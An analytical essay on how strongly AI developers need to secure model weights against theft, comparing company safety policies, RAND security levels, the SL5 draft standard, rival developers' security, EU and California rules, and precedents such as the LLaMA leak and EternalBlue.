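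The wording of the threshold also affects when a developer needs SL4. Anthropic's definition used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant actors and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. The older wording suits a closed-deployment argument better, because a state weapons programme belongs in U once the model makes it significantly more likely to succeed, even if the programme still needs a human expert.

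### Models that do AI research

A stolen model that speeds up AI research is dangerous because of what the thief could build with it. Google reasons that someone with enough computing power could use such a model to develop capabilities far beyond Google's other thresholds in a short time. The thief would then have new models that never had safeguards, with weapons and cyberattack abilities that the stolen model lacked. Google says this could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against rapidly improving, possibly superhuman systems. It therefore recommends "exceptional security" for models that can fully automate AI research, even if this substantially hinders innovation.

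Anthropic's threshold is broader, covering any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now the company tests only for AI research, partly because current systems are strongest there and partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats.

A model can meet Anthropic's definition by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It can also meet the definition through "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. At twice the rate, two years' progress happens in one, so if computing and better algorithms together normally yield a ninefold gain in a year, they would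 instead yield an 81-fold gain.

In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic required only ASL-3 for this ability but already expected to need protection against "state-level adversaries", especially if progress accelerated dramatically (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

The two companies differ over partial automation. If a model doubled the pace of AI progress without fully replacing any research team, Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4 and Google SL3. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Partial automation also matters for theft, since a state could gain a great deal from a model that still needs human colleagues.

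### Whether the weights matter without the workflow

One reason Google stops at SL3 when a model only accelerates research is that it expects the acceleration to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from the model alone. A model speeds up a laboratory partly because it can search the laboratory's code, start experiments on its computers and read the results. Someone who steals only the weights doesn't get that access. Google concludes that the weights matter less, which weakens the case for security measures that would substantially hinder innovation.

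This argument is good for most thieves but weakest for those SL3 fails to stop. A criminal syndicate has no AI laboratory in which to use the model, but SL3 should keep it out anyway. A state with a strong AI industry already has its own researchers, data centres and workflows.

Such a state could also steal the missing parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that research know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and because a short conversation can give away something valuable. Their experts judged that even OC1 attackers could feasibly obtain it by several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them. An intruder who can copy terabytes of weights from an SL3 system can probably take the research tools as well.

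The stolen model would also help to rebuild whatever was missing, since its main skill is AI engineering. The lack of a workflow would therefore probably delay a capable state by some months, which makes the theft less valuable but still leaves the state in U. Google doesn't use the argument for full automation, where a model that can do a whole team's work could presumably set up much of its own workflow.

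### Whether SL4 would stop a top-tier state

For automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue that theft will not make anyone, including teams "backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It says this would likely mean security roughly in line with SL4. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because only SL5 aims to stop a leading state's highest-priority operations. SL4 is therefore enough only if no top-tier state would make the model one of its top few targets.

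On cost alone, a state might well mount an OC5 operation. Such an operation can cost up to $1 billion, which is $990 million more than the most expensive OC4 operation. If the extra spending raised the chance of success from 20 to 70 per cent, it would be worthwhile for a state that valued the model at more than about $2 billion. For comparison, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on securing models that companies use internally.

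Money is probably not the main constraint, though. Even the most capable states can run only a few OC5 operations at once, so targeting an AI company would mean giving up another target, such as a rival's war plans. Few states can run any. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, less than the upper limit for a single OC5 operation. China, by contrast, has more than 175,000 hackers, if a 2023 remark by the FBI director is right, but most of them will not have the expertise an OC5 operation requires.

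The public evidence on how highly states value AI models is indirect. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) says that governments and others once saw advanced AI as commercial software but now view it as a strategic national asset. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American security agencies have warned that AI companies based in China are training their own models on American models' answers, a practice called distillation.

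Distillation is evidence of strong demand, but it also gives a state a reason not to attempt an expensive theft, because its companies can get part of what they want through the public service. If the developer keeps its best research model for internal use, outsiders have no answers to train on, and a state that wants the model has to steal it or build its own.

A state might settle for a standard operation against a model that has sped up research somewhat, but a major power would probably rank few targets above a model that could replace a leading laboratory's staff. A developer would need intelligence about the state's priorities to claim otherwise, and companies rarely have it.

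SL4 could also fail without an OC5 operation, because it is meant to stop only "most" standard operations and a leading state has the resources to keep trying.

SL4 might still be enough on some readings of Anthropic's recommendation. One reading depends on the words "significantly more likely". If a top-tier state already has a model only a few months behind the stolen one, the theft gains it only those months, so perhaps the state doesn't belong in U. But this reading is least convincing for the models the threshold covers, because a few months' lead is worth more when research moves at least twice as fast as usual.

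RAND's definition gives an OC5 operation years, and the developer may replace the model in that time. The operation could still succeed, because a state doesn't have to start again for each new model. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay undiscovered for years, and a foothold gained while pursuing one model would also help with its successor.

Anthropic also excludes actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, so SL4 could suffice if every top-tier state were bound by one. Without such an assumption, Anthropic's goal for automated research requires SL5. Google's recommendation of SL4 for full automation has the same weakness, although Google doesn't mention top-tier states there.

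### The case for building SL5 before anyone needs it

The main argument for working on SL5 now is that it takes years to build. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. The aim is "optionality", or having the tools ready so that the government or a company can raise security quickly if a model turns out to be strategically important. Nevo doesn't ask developers to operate at SL5 immediately, and argues that preparing the tools would not in itself slow AI development.

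According to Nevo, companies will not do enough about security by themselves, because spending heavily on it puts them behind competitors that don't, and because they bear only part of the damage from a compromise. For example, if a foreign power hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer.

The programme would cover software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. Government researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that critical programs behave as intended. Intelligence agencies would attack AI companies' systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. The most expensive part would be a set of government-owned data centres, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. The first sites would be small pilots that could run models but not train them from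 scratch. They could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from AI companies and government, published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, which supplement a catalogue of US government security controls. It concentrates on work that developers have to start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves many other necessary controls for later versions.

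In the draft's design, the developer trains and uses its models on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort to enter the rooms that house the network.

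This design is awkward for a closed deployment because a developer cannot serve the public from a network with no outside connections. A model held this way is available only inside the company. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in a talk on the subject that it was an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at all under SL5 (*Security*, 2025). If it could not, a developer could never claim SL5 for a model that it also sells to customers over the internet.

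The draft answers that customers will matter less by then. Its main use case is a company approaching fully automated AI research, and it predicts that such a company will get more value from using the model internally than from selling access to it. That is plausible for a company's best research model, but much less so for the models that bring in its revenue, which may be only slightly weaker.

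The paper leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state. It also finds that current AI chips fall short of the requirements. The commercial security claims for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, exclude physical attacks. SL5 is therefore mostly a plan for now, and a developer cannot base a safety argument on it.

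Thiergart gives another reason to want SL5, which would hold even if China's models had caught up with America's. Once AI is doing most of the research, each side has a strong incentive to sabotage the other's work, and a laboratory that lost weeks or months might never recover. This is a serious argument for protecting AI companies, but a closed-deployment argument fails only if someone copies the weights, so a developer worried solely about misuse of stolen weights cannot use the risk of sabotage to justify SL5.

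### A minimum level for models used inside the company

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a different rule, under which the required security depends partly on where the company uses the model. Companies would list the models they use internally and identify those that pose more risk than their best public model. By default, they would secure those models against OC4 attackers or stronger ones, which means at least SL4 in RAND's terms. This would be a substantial change, since recent security reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

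The essay's best argument is that capability thresholds can miss models that a company doesn't plan to release. A company usually tests a model against its thresholds when it plans to release it. But staff may also make a version for a small safety experiment, perhaps by training it further on biological data to see how dangerous it could become. If the company never plans to release that version, it may never test it, and so never raise the security around it. A default minimum level of security would protect that version even if no one tested it.

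The essay also gives as a reason for extra security the "helpful-only" models that companies keep, without trained refusals, for evaluations. This reason is weaker, because refusals are so easy to remove from a stolen model that stealing a version without them saves little work. A model that is more capable than any publicly available one, or that has extra training in a dangerous subject, is much more valuable to steal.

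An OC4 minimum would leave a state less to steal during the months when a company's newest model is still internal. It would not solve the problem of automated research, because a state might mount an OC5 operation to steal an internal model that can replace the company's researchers.

### What isolation costs

The usual objection to SL4 and SL5 is that no company could meet them and stay competitive. Many of the complaints are fair. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart thinks that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that strict separation of information between teams would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to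 move to a remote data centre.

Protecting know-how as well as weights is even more burdensome. For the highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. A company that protected only its weights could avoid much of this, but a state might then steal the research methods that make the weights more useful.

Whether isolation is worth the slowdown depends partly on how far ahead the developer is. Suppose isolation slows research by 20 per cent for a year, losing 2.4 months of progress, and cuts the chance of a theft that year from 40 to 10 per cent. If a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead over the thief, isolation saves 3.6 months of lead on average, so it is worthwhile even before counting any harm from misuse. With a six-month lead it saves only 1.8 months, and the developer needs the safety benefit to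 justify it. These numbers are invented, and a developer could measure the real slowdown more easily than the other quantities.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with a progress log, describes an attempt to do so. In April 2026 the company began work on two "moonshot" security projects, one of them a mock research environment under extreme security. In May it moved the deadline from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements first. After early discussions, it was also "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

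By October Anthropic was more positive. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and had studied the systems that would take longest to adapt to a network without outside connections. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

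These results weaken the claim that isolation is unworkable. They don't show that the loss of productivity would be acceptable, because Anthropic hasn't published that loss, which the prototypes were meant to measure. They also don't show that the environments would stop a state. Anthropic says it did not focus on physical security of a matching standard, and a top-tier state could send people into a building as well as attack over a network. The company added data-centre security goals to its roadmap in the same month.

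The cost of a security level doesn't affect whether a lower level is enough. If only SL5 would keep a model from those who could do the harm, and SL5 is too expensive or doesn't exist yet, the developer has no closed-deployment argument for that harm. It may still build the model, but it has to justify that decision another way.

In October 2026 Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 security in 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, a developer will hold such a system for at least a year before it can claim even a plausible defence against a top-tier state's highest-priority operations.

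## The view that one developer cannot settle the required level alone

Several companies may hold models of similar ability. A thief who fails to steal one company's model can then try another's, so excellent security at a single company does little to keep dangerous actors from obtaining that ability. Some developers conclude that the security level they need depends partly on how well others protect comparable models.

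### What a rival's weak security does to one's own

The argument is strongest when a rival has published its weights. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks as much as the developer's own, a criminal syndicate has no reason to spend $1 million stealing the developer's copy. Moving from SL2 to SL4 would then slow the developer's research and prevent almost no attacks.

A rival that keeps its model closed but guards it badly weakens the case for strong security less. Suppose n developers hold equally dangerous models, and let pᵢ be the chance that someone steals developer i's weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy escapes is

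1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If developer 1 lowers its own chance of theft by Δ, the total falls by

Δ × (1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which is Δ multiplied by the chance that nobody else loses a copy. Take two developers that each have a 40 per cent chance of theft (an invented figure). The chance that at least one copy escapes is 64 per cent. If one developer gets its own chance down to 10 per cent, the total falls by 18 points to 46 per cent. If the other then does the same, the total falls by a further 27 points to 19 per cent. Good security is therefore worth more when others have it too, and it is worth nothing if another developer publishes its weights.

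The formula probably overstates what one developer can achieve alone. A thief who finds one company too difficult will put more effort into an easier rival, which raises the chance that the rival's weights are stolen.

### How the reasoning enters company policy

Google presents its recommended levels as the minimum the whole field should apply, and expects them to be "of limited social utility" if the field does not. It repeats the point for models that can fully automate AI research, for which it recommends SL4.

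Google also gives itself two ways to use less security than it recommends. It may adjust a recommendation if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It may also judge its security adequate because that security matches or exceeds the security of similar models.

Matching is a weak test because the wording doesn't require the other model to be adequately protected. Two companies at SL2 could each point to the other and pass, while a competent syndicate could steal the weights from both. OpenAI has taken a similar position, saying it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival laboratory releases high-risk AI (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

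Anthropic's policy used to commit it to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, calling the difficulty a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. RAND judged that a company would probably need help from the national security community to stop the most capable attackers, which is another reason to doubt that one developer could reach the highest security levels alone.

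The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the industry. The difference is small for a model that helps beginners make known weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. It makes no such forecast for novel weapons or automated research, the two thresholds at which it recommends roughly SL4. Its plan for automated research includes ambitious security projects and much fuller logging of its own AI development, but does not set a security level. Anthropic could therefore build and use a model at that threshold with security below SL4 without breaking its policy, although it must discuss in its regular risk reports whether it meets the standard it recommends.

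Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. One applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have reached the automated-research threshold. If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it does. The commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that argument, so if two companies with weak security both adopted it, neither would have to improve first. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any major improvement by a competitor that it could copy at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

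### Actors bound by the same rules

Where Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, it matches that level to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Actors inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

An actor that joins the regime leaves U, the set of actors who must not get the weights, because it has to put full safeguards on any dangerous model it runs and so cannot freely use a stolen copy to cause harm. If every state able to mount OC5 operations joined, developers would not need SL5. If every state able to mount OC4 operations joined as well, SL3 might be enough against the remaining outsiders.

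To work, the regime has to cover how members secure models as well as how they use them. A member state that stole a model and stored it at SL2 could lose it to a syndicate outside the regime. Members also need some way to detect cheating, because thefts by leading states often go unnoticed, and a state that secretly ran a stolen research model might gain a great deal before anyone found out.

A state could also withdraw from the regime, and a developer that had relied on it could not replace the lost protection in time, because SL5 takes years to build. These are still questions about how to design the regime, which Anthropic advocates but which doesn't exist yet. Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments and governments to harmonise their rules. Until such a regime exists, the exemption doesn't lower the security level any developer needs.

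### Policies that name no RAND level

Many developers do not use RAND's scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Eleven of the companies covered weight security, and the table shows how five of them, including the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, described their aims.

| Developer | Aim for the weights | Attackers named |
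|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Robust controls, including threat modelling, layered defences and access management | None |
| xAI | Prevent theft of critical model information | A motivated non-state actor |
| Microsoft, for high-risk models | Protect against theft | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| Meta, for critical-risk models | Prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | None |
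| G42, at its own level 2 | Make theft highly unlikely | Malicious individuals and organisations, including state-sponsored ones |

For a closed-deployment argument, the attacker a developer names matters more than the label it gives its security level. G42's level 2, for example, is meant to resist state-sponsored groups, whereas RAND's SL2 is meant to stop individual professional hackers. xAI's and Microsoft's aims are close to RAND's goal for SL3, so a developer that achieved them could build an argument on them. Meta's aim depends on what is commercially practicable, so it gives no assurance that its security would stop any particular attacker.

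xAI explains its security by the need to stop advanced AI from spreading. It therefore also tries to prevent others from extracting its models' reasoning on a large scale, since they could use the results to reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power. Even perfect weight security would not stop that.

OpenAI's reasons are mostly about flexibility. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys a model with High capability, and also during development at the more dangerous Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, aligns the company's security programme with general standards such as ISO 27001. It describes a "risk-based approach" that directs resources where they are most useful and adapts controls as risks change.

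That is a good reason to avoid a fixed list of controls. Anthropic also came to think such lists were too rigid for future models, but it still specifies which actors a developer's argument must address. OpenAI could also specify the actors and keep its flexibility.

Leaving the response open can also mean pausing work while the developer decides what security it needs. ailabwatch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its model Astra might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they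 met those requirements. The controls include isolating risky workloads from the internet, which should hinder thieves as well as contain the model, but OpenAI does not specify which thieves the controls should stop. It plans to revise its framework.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

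The final text of the Code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires a signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and the goal must take into account the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. The Code does not list state attackers, so a developer has to include them only if it expects them to attack.

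The signatory must explain to the EU's AI Office, in a report on each model, how its measures meet the goal. The Code cites RAND's 2024 study as an example of guidance that the developer can compare its measures with, but does not require a particular RAND security level. It also lists specific measures, such as encryption, a register of every stored copy of the weights, and background checks. A signatory that departs from these must achieve the same objectives another way.

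Developers can therefore follow the Code and still choose different levels for similar models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with the Code, uses SL3 for a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. Google recommends SL2+ at its cyber threshold. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the template's choices and that they may not be sufficient.

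The Code also contains a version of the argument from rivals. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Outsiders can check this condition more easily than Google's comparison with similar models, and a rival's badly guarded closed model does not count. The Code does not specify how to treat a model that is weaker overall than the downloadable one but better at virology. A developer that used the exemption for such a model could not claim to be keeping dangerous biological help from thieves.

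California's SB 53 requires less detail about attackers. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law does not set a security level or require developers to distinguish a hobbyist from a foreign intelligence service.

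It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that writes SL3 into its framework therefore takes on a legal duty that a developer with a vaguer aim avoids, which may discourage developers from being precise. Developers can also redact published details to protect their cybersecurity, so the public may not learn which attackers they had in mind.

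California is stricter than the EU about risks that competitors' models also pose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already public in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot discount its model's dangerous answers on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same ones. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also records the view that "collective safety" depends partly on each developer taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

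### Little added risk, or no dangerous users

A developer that bases its argument on how secure its rivals are can support the marginal claim that theft of its model would add little risk, but not the absolute claim that nobody dangerous will have the capability.

Suppose five developers hold equally capable models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen within a year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 67 per cent. If one developer made theft from its own systems impossible, it would still be about 59 per cent. Each developer can truthfully claim that its own weakness adds only about eight points, even though a dangerous actor will probably get the capability.

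If the rival's model is free to download, the marginal argument also undermines the case for closed deployment. A malicious customer gains as little from the developer's service as a thief gains from its weights, so the service's refusals and classifiers also prevent little harm. The developer is then arguing that it can no longer prevent the harm. If the rival's model is closed but badly guarded, the service's safeguards still matter, because they keep the ability from customers who can't steal weights.

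The thresholds mostly do not depend on what rivals release, because their baselines are fixed. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI measures how much a model helps beginners with biological and chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under Google's rules, a model can therefore cross a threshold and still receive less than the recommended security because other developers protect similar models no better. The developer should then say openly that the model is dangerous and that it has decided extra security would not help much.

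Anthropic's rules require it to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own model adds little to that risk, it must report how its abilities and protections compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

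People who hold this view can therefore reply that they never promised the absolute claim, because no single company can make it true. They can add that if a careful developer fell behind, it would do more harm than good, since less careful ones would then lead. In Anthropic's version, bad behavior by rivals changes what the company itself promises but not its recommendation of roughly SL4.

This is a reasonable account of what one company can promise, but it means the company may not have a closed-deployment argument. It also assumes that better security would make a developer lose its position. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called "great cost", without waiting for competitors to do the same. That is some evidence against the assumption, but SL4 would probably be far more demanding, so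 it shows only that a leading company can bear the burden of some protection alone.

A marginal claim also requires information that developers often lack. They rarely know how well a closed rival protects its weights or what its unreleased models can do. The claim is much easier to support when the comparison is with an open model, whose abilities they can test directly.

### When one model is well ahead

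If no other developer has a model comparable to the leading developer's, a thief cannot get the capability anywhere else. Every other developer's chance of losing such a model is then zero in the formula above, so each percentage point by which the leader reduces its own chance of theft reduces the total by a full point. The marginal claim is therefore false for this model, and the leader needs whatever security level the absolute claim requires.

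Google's comparison with similar models gives no reason to relax security here, because no similar models exist. The EU's exemption does not apply either. Anthropic has committed to require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The argument must be in line with Anthropic's industry recommendations, and the company will delay development and deployment as needed.

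The commitment is narrow. "Highly capable" refers only to the automated-research threshold, so a lead in designing novel weapons does not trigger the commitment. Clear evidence about competitors will also be hard to get if they keep their best models internal. The duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which could happen if a state stole the weights and so had an equally good model. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances but does not commit to doing so.

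A lead also shrinks with time. Suppose an equally capable open model appears ten months after the leader finishes training. A theft at the end of the first month gives the thief nine months with capabilities the public doesn't have, while a theft at the end of the ninth gives only one. The leader therefore needs its strongest security at the start and can relax it later.

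## Whether stolen weights stay with the thief, and whether the thief can use them

In the blackout example, the developer needed SL3 or SL4 depending on whether the state service kept the stolen weights to itself. The same question arises for a model that is dangerous mainly because it helps beginners. If a state's copy later turns up on a public forum, the developer should have kept the state out too. Google DeepMind's case for SL2+ at its weapons threshold is based on who can steal the weights, so it works only if thieves rarely pass them on.

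The chance that beginners end up with a useful copy of weights stolen by a state is roughly

s × t × u

where s is the chance of the theft, t is the chance that the copy then spreads, and u is the chance that the people it reaches can run it and get help from it that they could not get elsewhere. If s is 30 per cent, t is 10 per cent and u is 50 per cent (all invented), the result is 1.5 per cent. The developer's security affects mainly s. The number of thieves matters as well: if three states each hold a copy, and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of spreading, the chance that at least one spreads is 27 per cent.

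### Which thieves would share

Criminals have the clearest reason to publish stolen weights. Ransomware gangs already threaten to release stolen files unless the victim pays, and they have to carry out the threat sometimes to stay credible. A gang could do the same with a developer's weights. Political hackers might publish them without asking for money. A state has much less reason to publish, because that would give its rivals the model and alert the developer to the intrusion. The exception might be a state so far behind in AI that it would rather ruin the leader's business than use the model itself.

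In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a quick list of motives for stealing weights, Banerjee argues that thieves would not profit from selling the public access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. This is convincing for ordinary customers, but someone who wants help with an attack can't buy a model without safeguards from OpenAI and might pay a thief well for one.

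The thief could also keep the weights and sell access to the model. A market for illicit access already exists. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access to American models at a fraction of the official price. For a closed-deployment argument, anyone who can send requests to a stolen copy counts as having it, even if the weights never leave the thief's servers. However, each extra customer makes the developer more likely to discover the theft.

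States sometimes pass on what they have stolen, or fail to stop their own people from doing so. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a European uranium-enrichment company to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Stolen weights would be far easier to copy than centrifuges. But a government that gave a proxy group a model able to help with a pandemic weapon would risk infecting its own population.

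The state seems more likely to give the weights to its own AI companies, since they have the engineers and data centres to use the model. The danger then depends on what those companies publish. A company could train an open model on the stolen model's answers, which would give the public much of the stolen model's ability without anyone leaking the weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, describes a similar spread among Chinese developers, who can freely learn from each other's models once one of them has acquired an American model's abilities.

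The remaining way for stolen weights to spread is a second theft. A state could protect a stolen model very well by keeping it on one isolated machine, but then it could make little use of the model. Each agency or contractor that gets access is another place from which other thieves could steal the weights.

The thieves most likely to share are therefore the ones SL3 is meant to stop. This strengthens the case for SL3 over SL2, because a criminal group that doesn't want a biological weapon might still publish a model that helps others make one. The case for SL4 is weaker, and depends on how often states lose the weights they steal or give them to companies that publish models.

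### Known thefts and leaks

There is little direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. In February 2026, Google reported more attempts to copy its models through ordinary access but had observed no direct attacks on frontier models, according to *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026). American security agencies' accusations against Chinese companies in September also concerned models' answers, not stolen weights.

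None of this rules out a theft, because the best state attacks rarely come to light. Known cases therefore probably understate how often thefts happen and overstate how often stolen material spreads.

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. A Mistral model leaked in a similar way in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had posted a compressed version of an older model.

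In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence about what a foreign intelligence service would do with a copy it had worked hard to steal. They are better evidence about the speed of a public leak, but the comparison is still limited because the models differ in size. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as the largest open models of 2026, which are too big to fit on a laptop.

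A closer precedent for a second theft is EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it, along with other NSA tools, and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

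The NSA is as capable as any OC5 attacker and had strong reasons to keep EternalBlue secret, yet it lost control of it. So a developer can't assume that a state that steals weights will keep them from others just because it wants to. North Korea later used EternalBlue. It had capable hackers, but the tool was probably better than what they would have built themselves. If a leading state loses control of a stolen model, the first to benefit may similarly be a weaker state or a syndicate, and only later a beginner.

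The comparison is weaker in other respects. EternalBlue was a small program that ran on an ordinary computer, whereas a large model takes up more than a terabyte and needs a specialised server. Spies also have to send a hacking tool to their targets, who may capture it, but they can use a stolen model for years without its weights leaving their building. On the other hand, there is no equivalent of a patch for a stolen model, whereas Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and much of the damage fell on people who had not installed the patch.

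### What it takes to run a stolen model

The developers of leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, but a large open model gives a rough idea of what a thief would need. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The machine running it still has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

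Most of the weights take up four bits (half a byte) each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Scaling factors and some higher-precision parts bring the total to a little over 1.5 terabytes. An Nvidia B300, the processor used in GB300 systems, has about 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them hold about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves room for the model's working data. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with the free vLLM software, also gives eight GB300 processors as the minimum.

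A thief could rent the GPUs instead of buying them. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median on-demand price of $9.32 an hour for a B300 in early November 2026. Eight would cost about $75 an hour, or $1,800 a day. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for late November, which would bring the cost of eight to nearly $2,100 a day.

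The next table shows how much time each tier's budget would buy at the lower price. RAND's budgets are for the theft itself, so they are only a rough guide to what an attacker could spend afterwards.

| Tier | Budget | Use of one eight-processor server |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 13 hours |
| OC2 | $10,000 | Five and a half days |
| OC3 | $1 million | 18 months |
| OC4 | $10 million | 15 servers for a year |
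| OC5 | $1 billion | About 1,500 servers for a year |

If price were the only barrier, even a hobbyist could use the model for an hour a day for nearly two weeks. An individual professional could run it continuously for most of a week, and a syndicate could run it for as long as it was likely to want. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the barrier higher because well-resourced actors hold most of the computing power and technical skill that frontier models require. That seems right for retraining such a model or serving thousands of users, but less so for a single attacker who wants advice.

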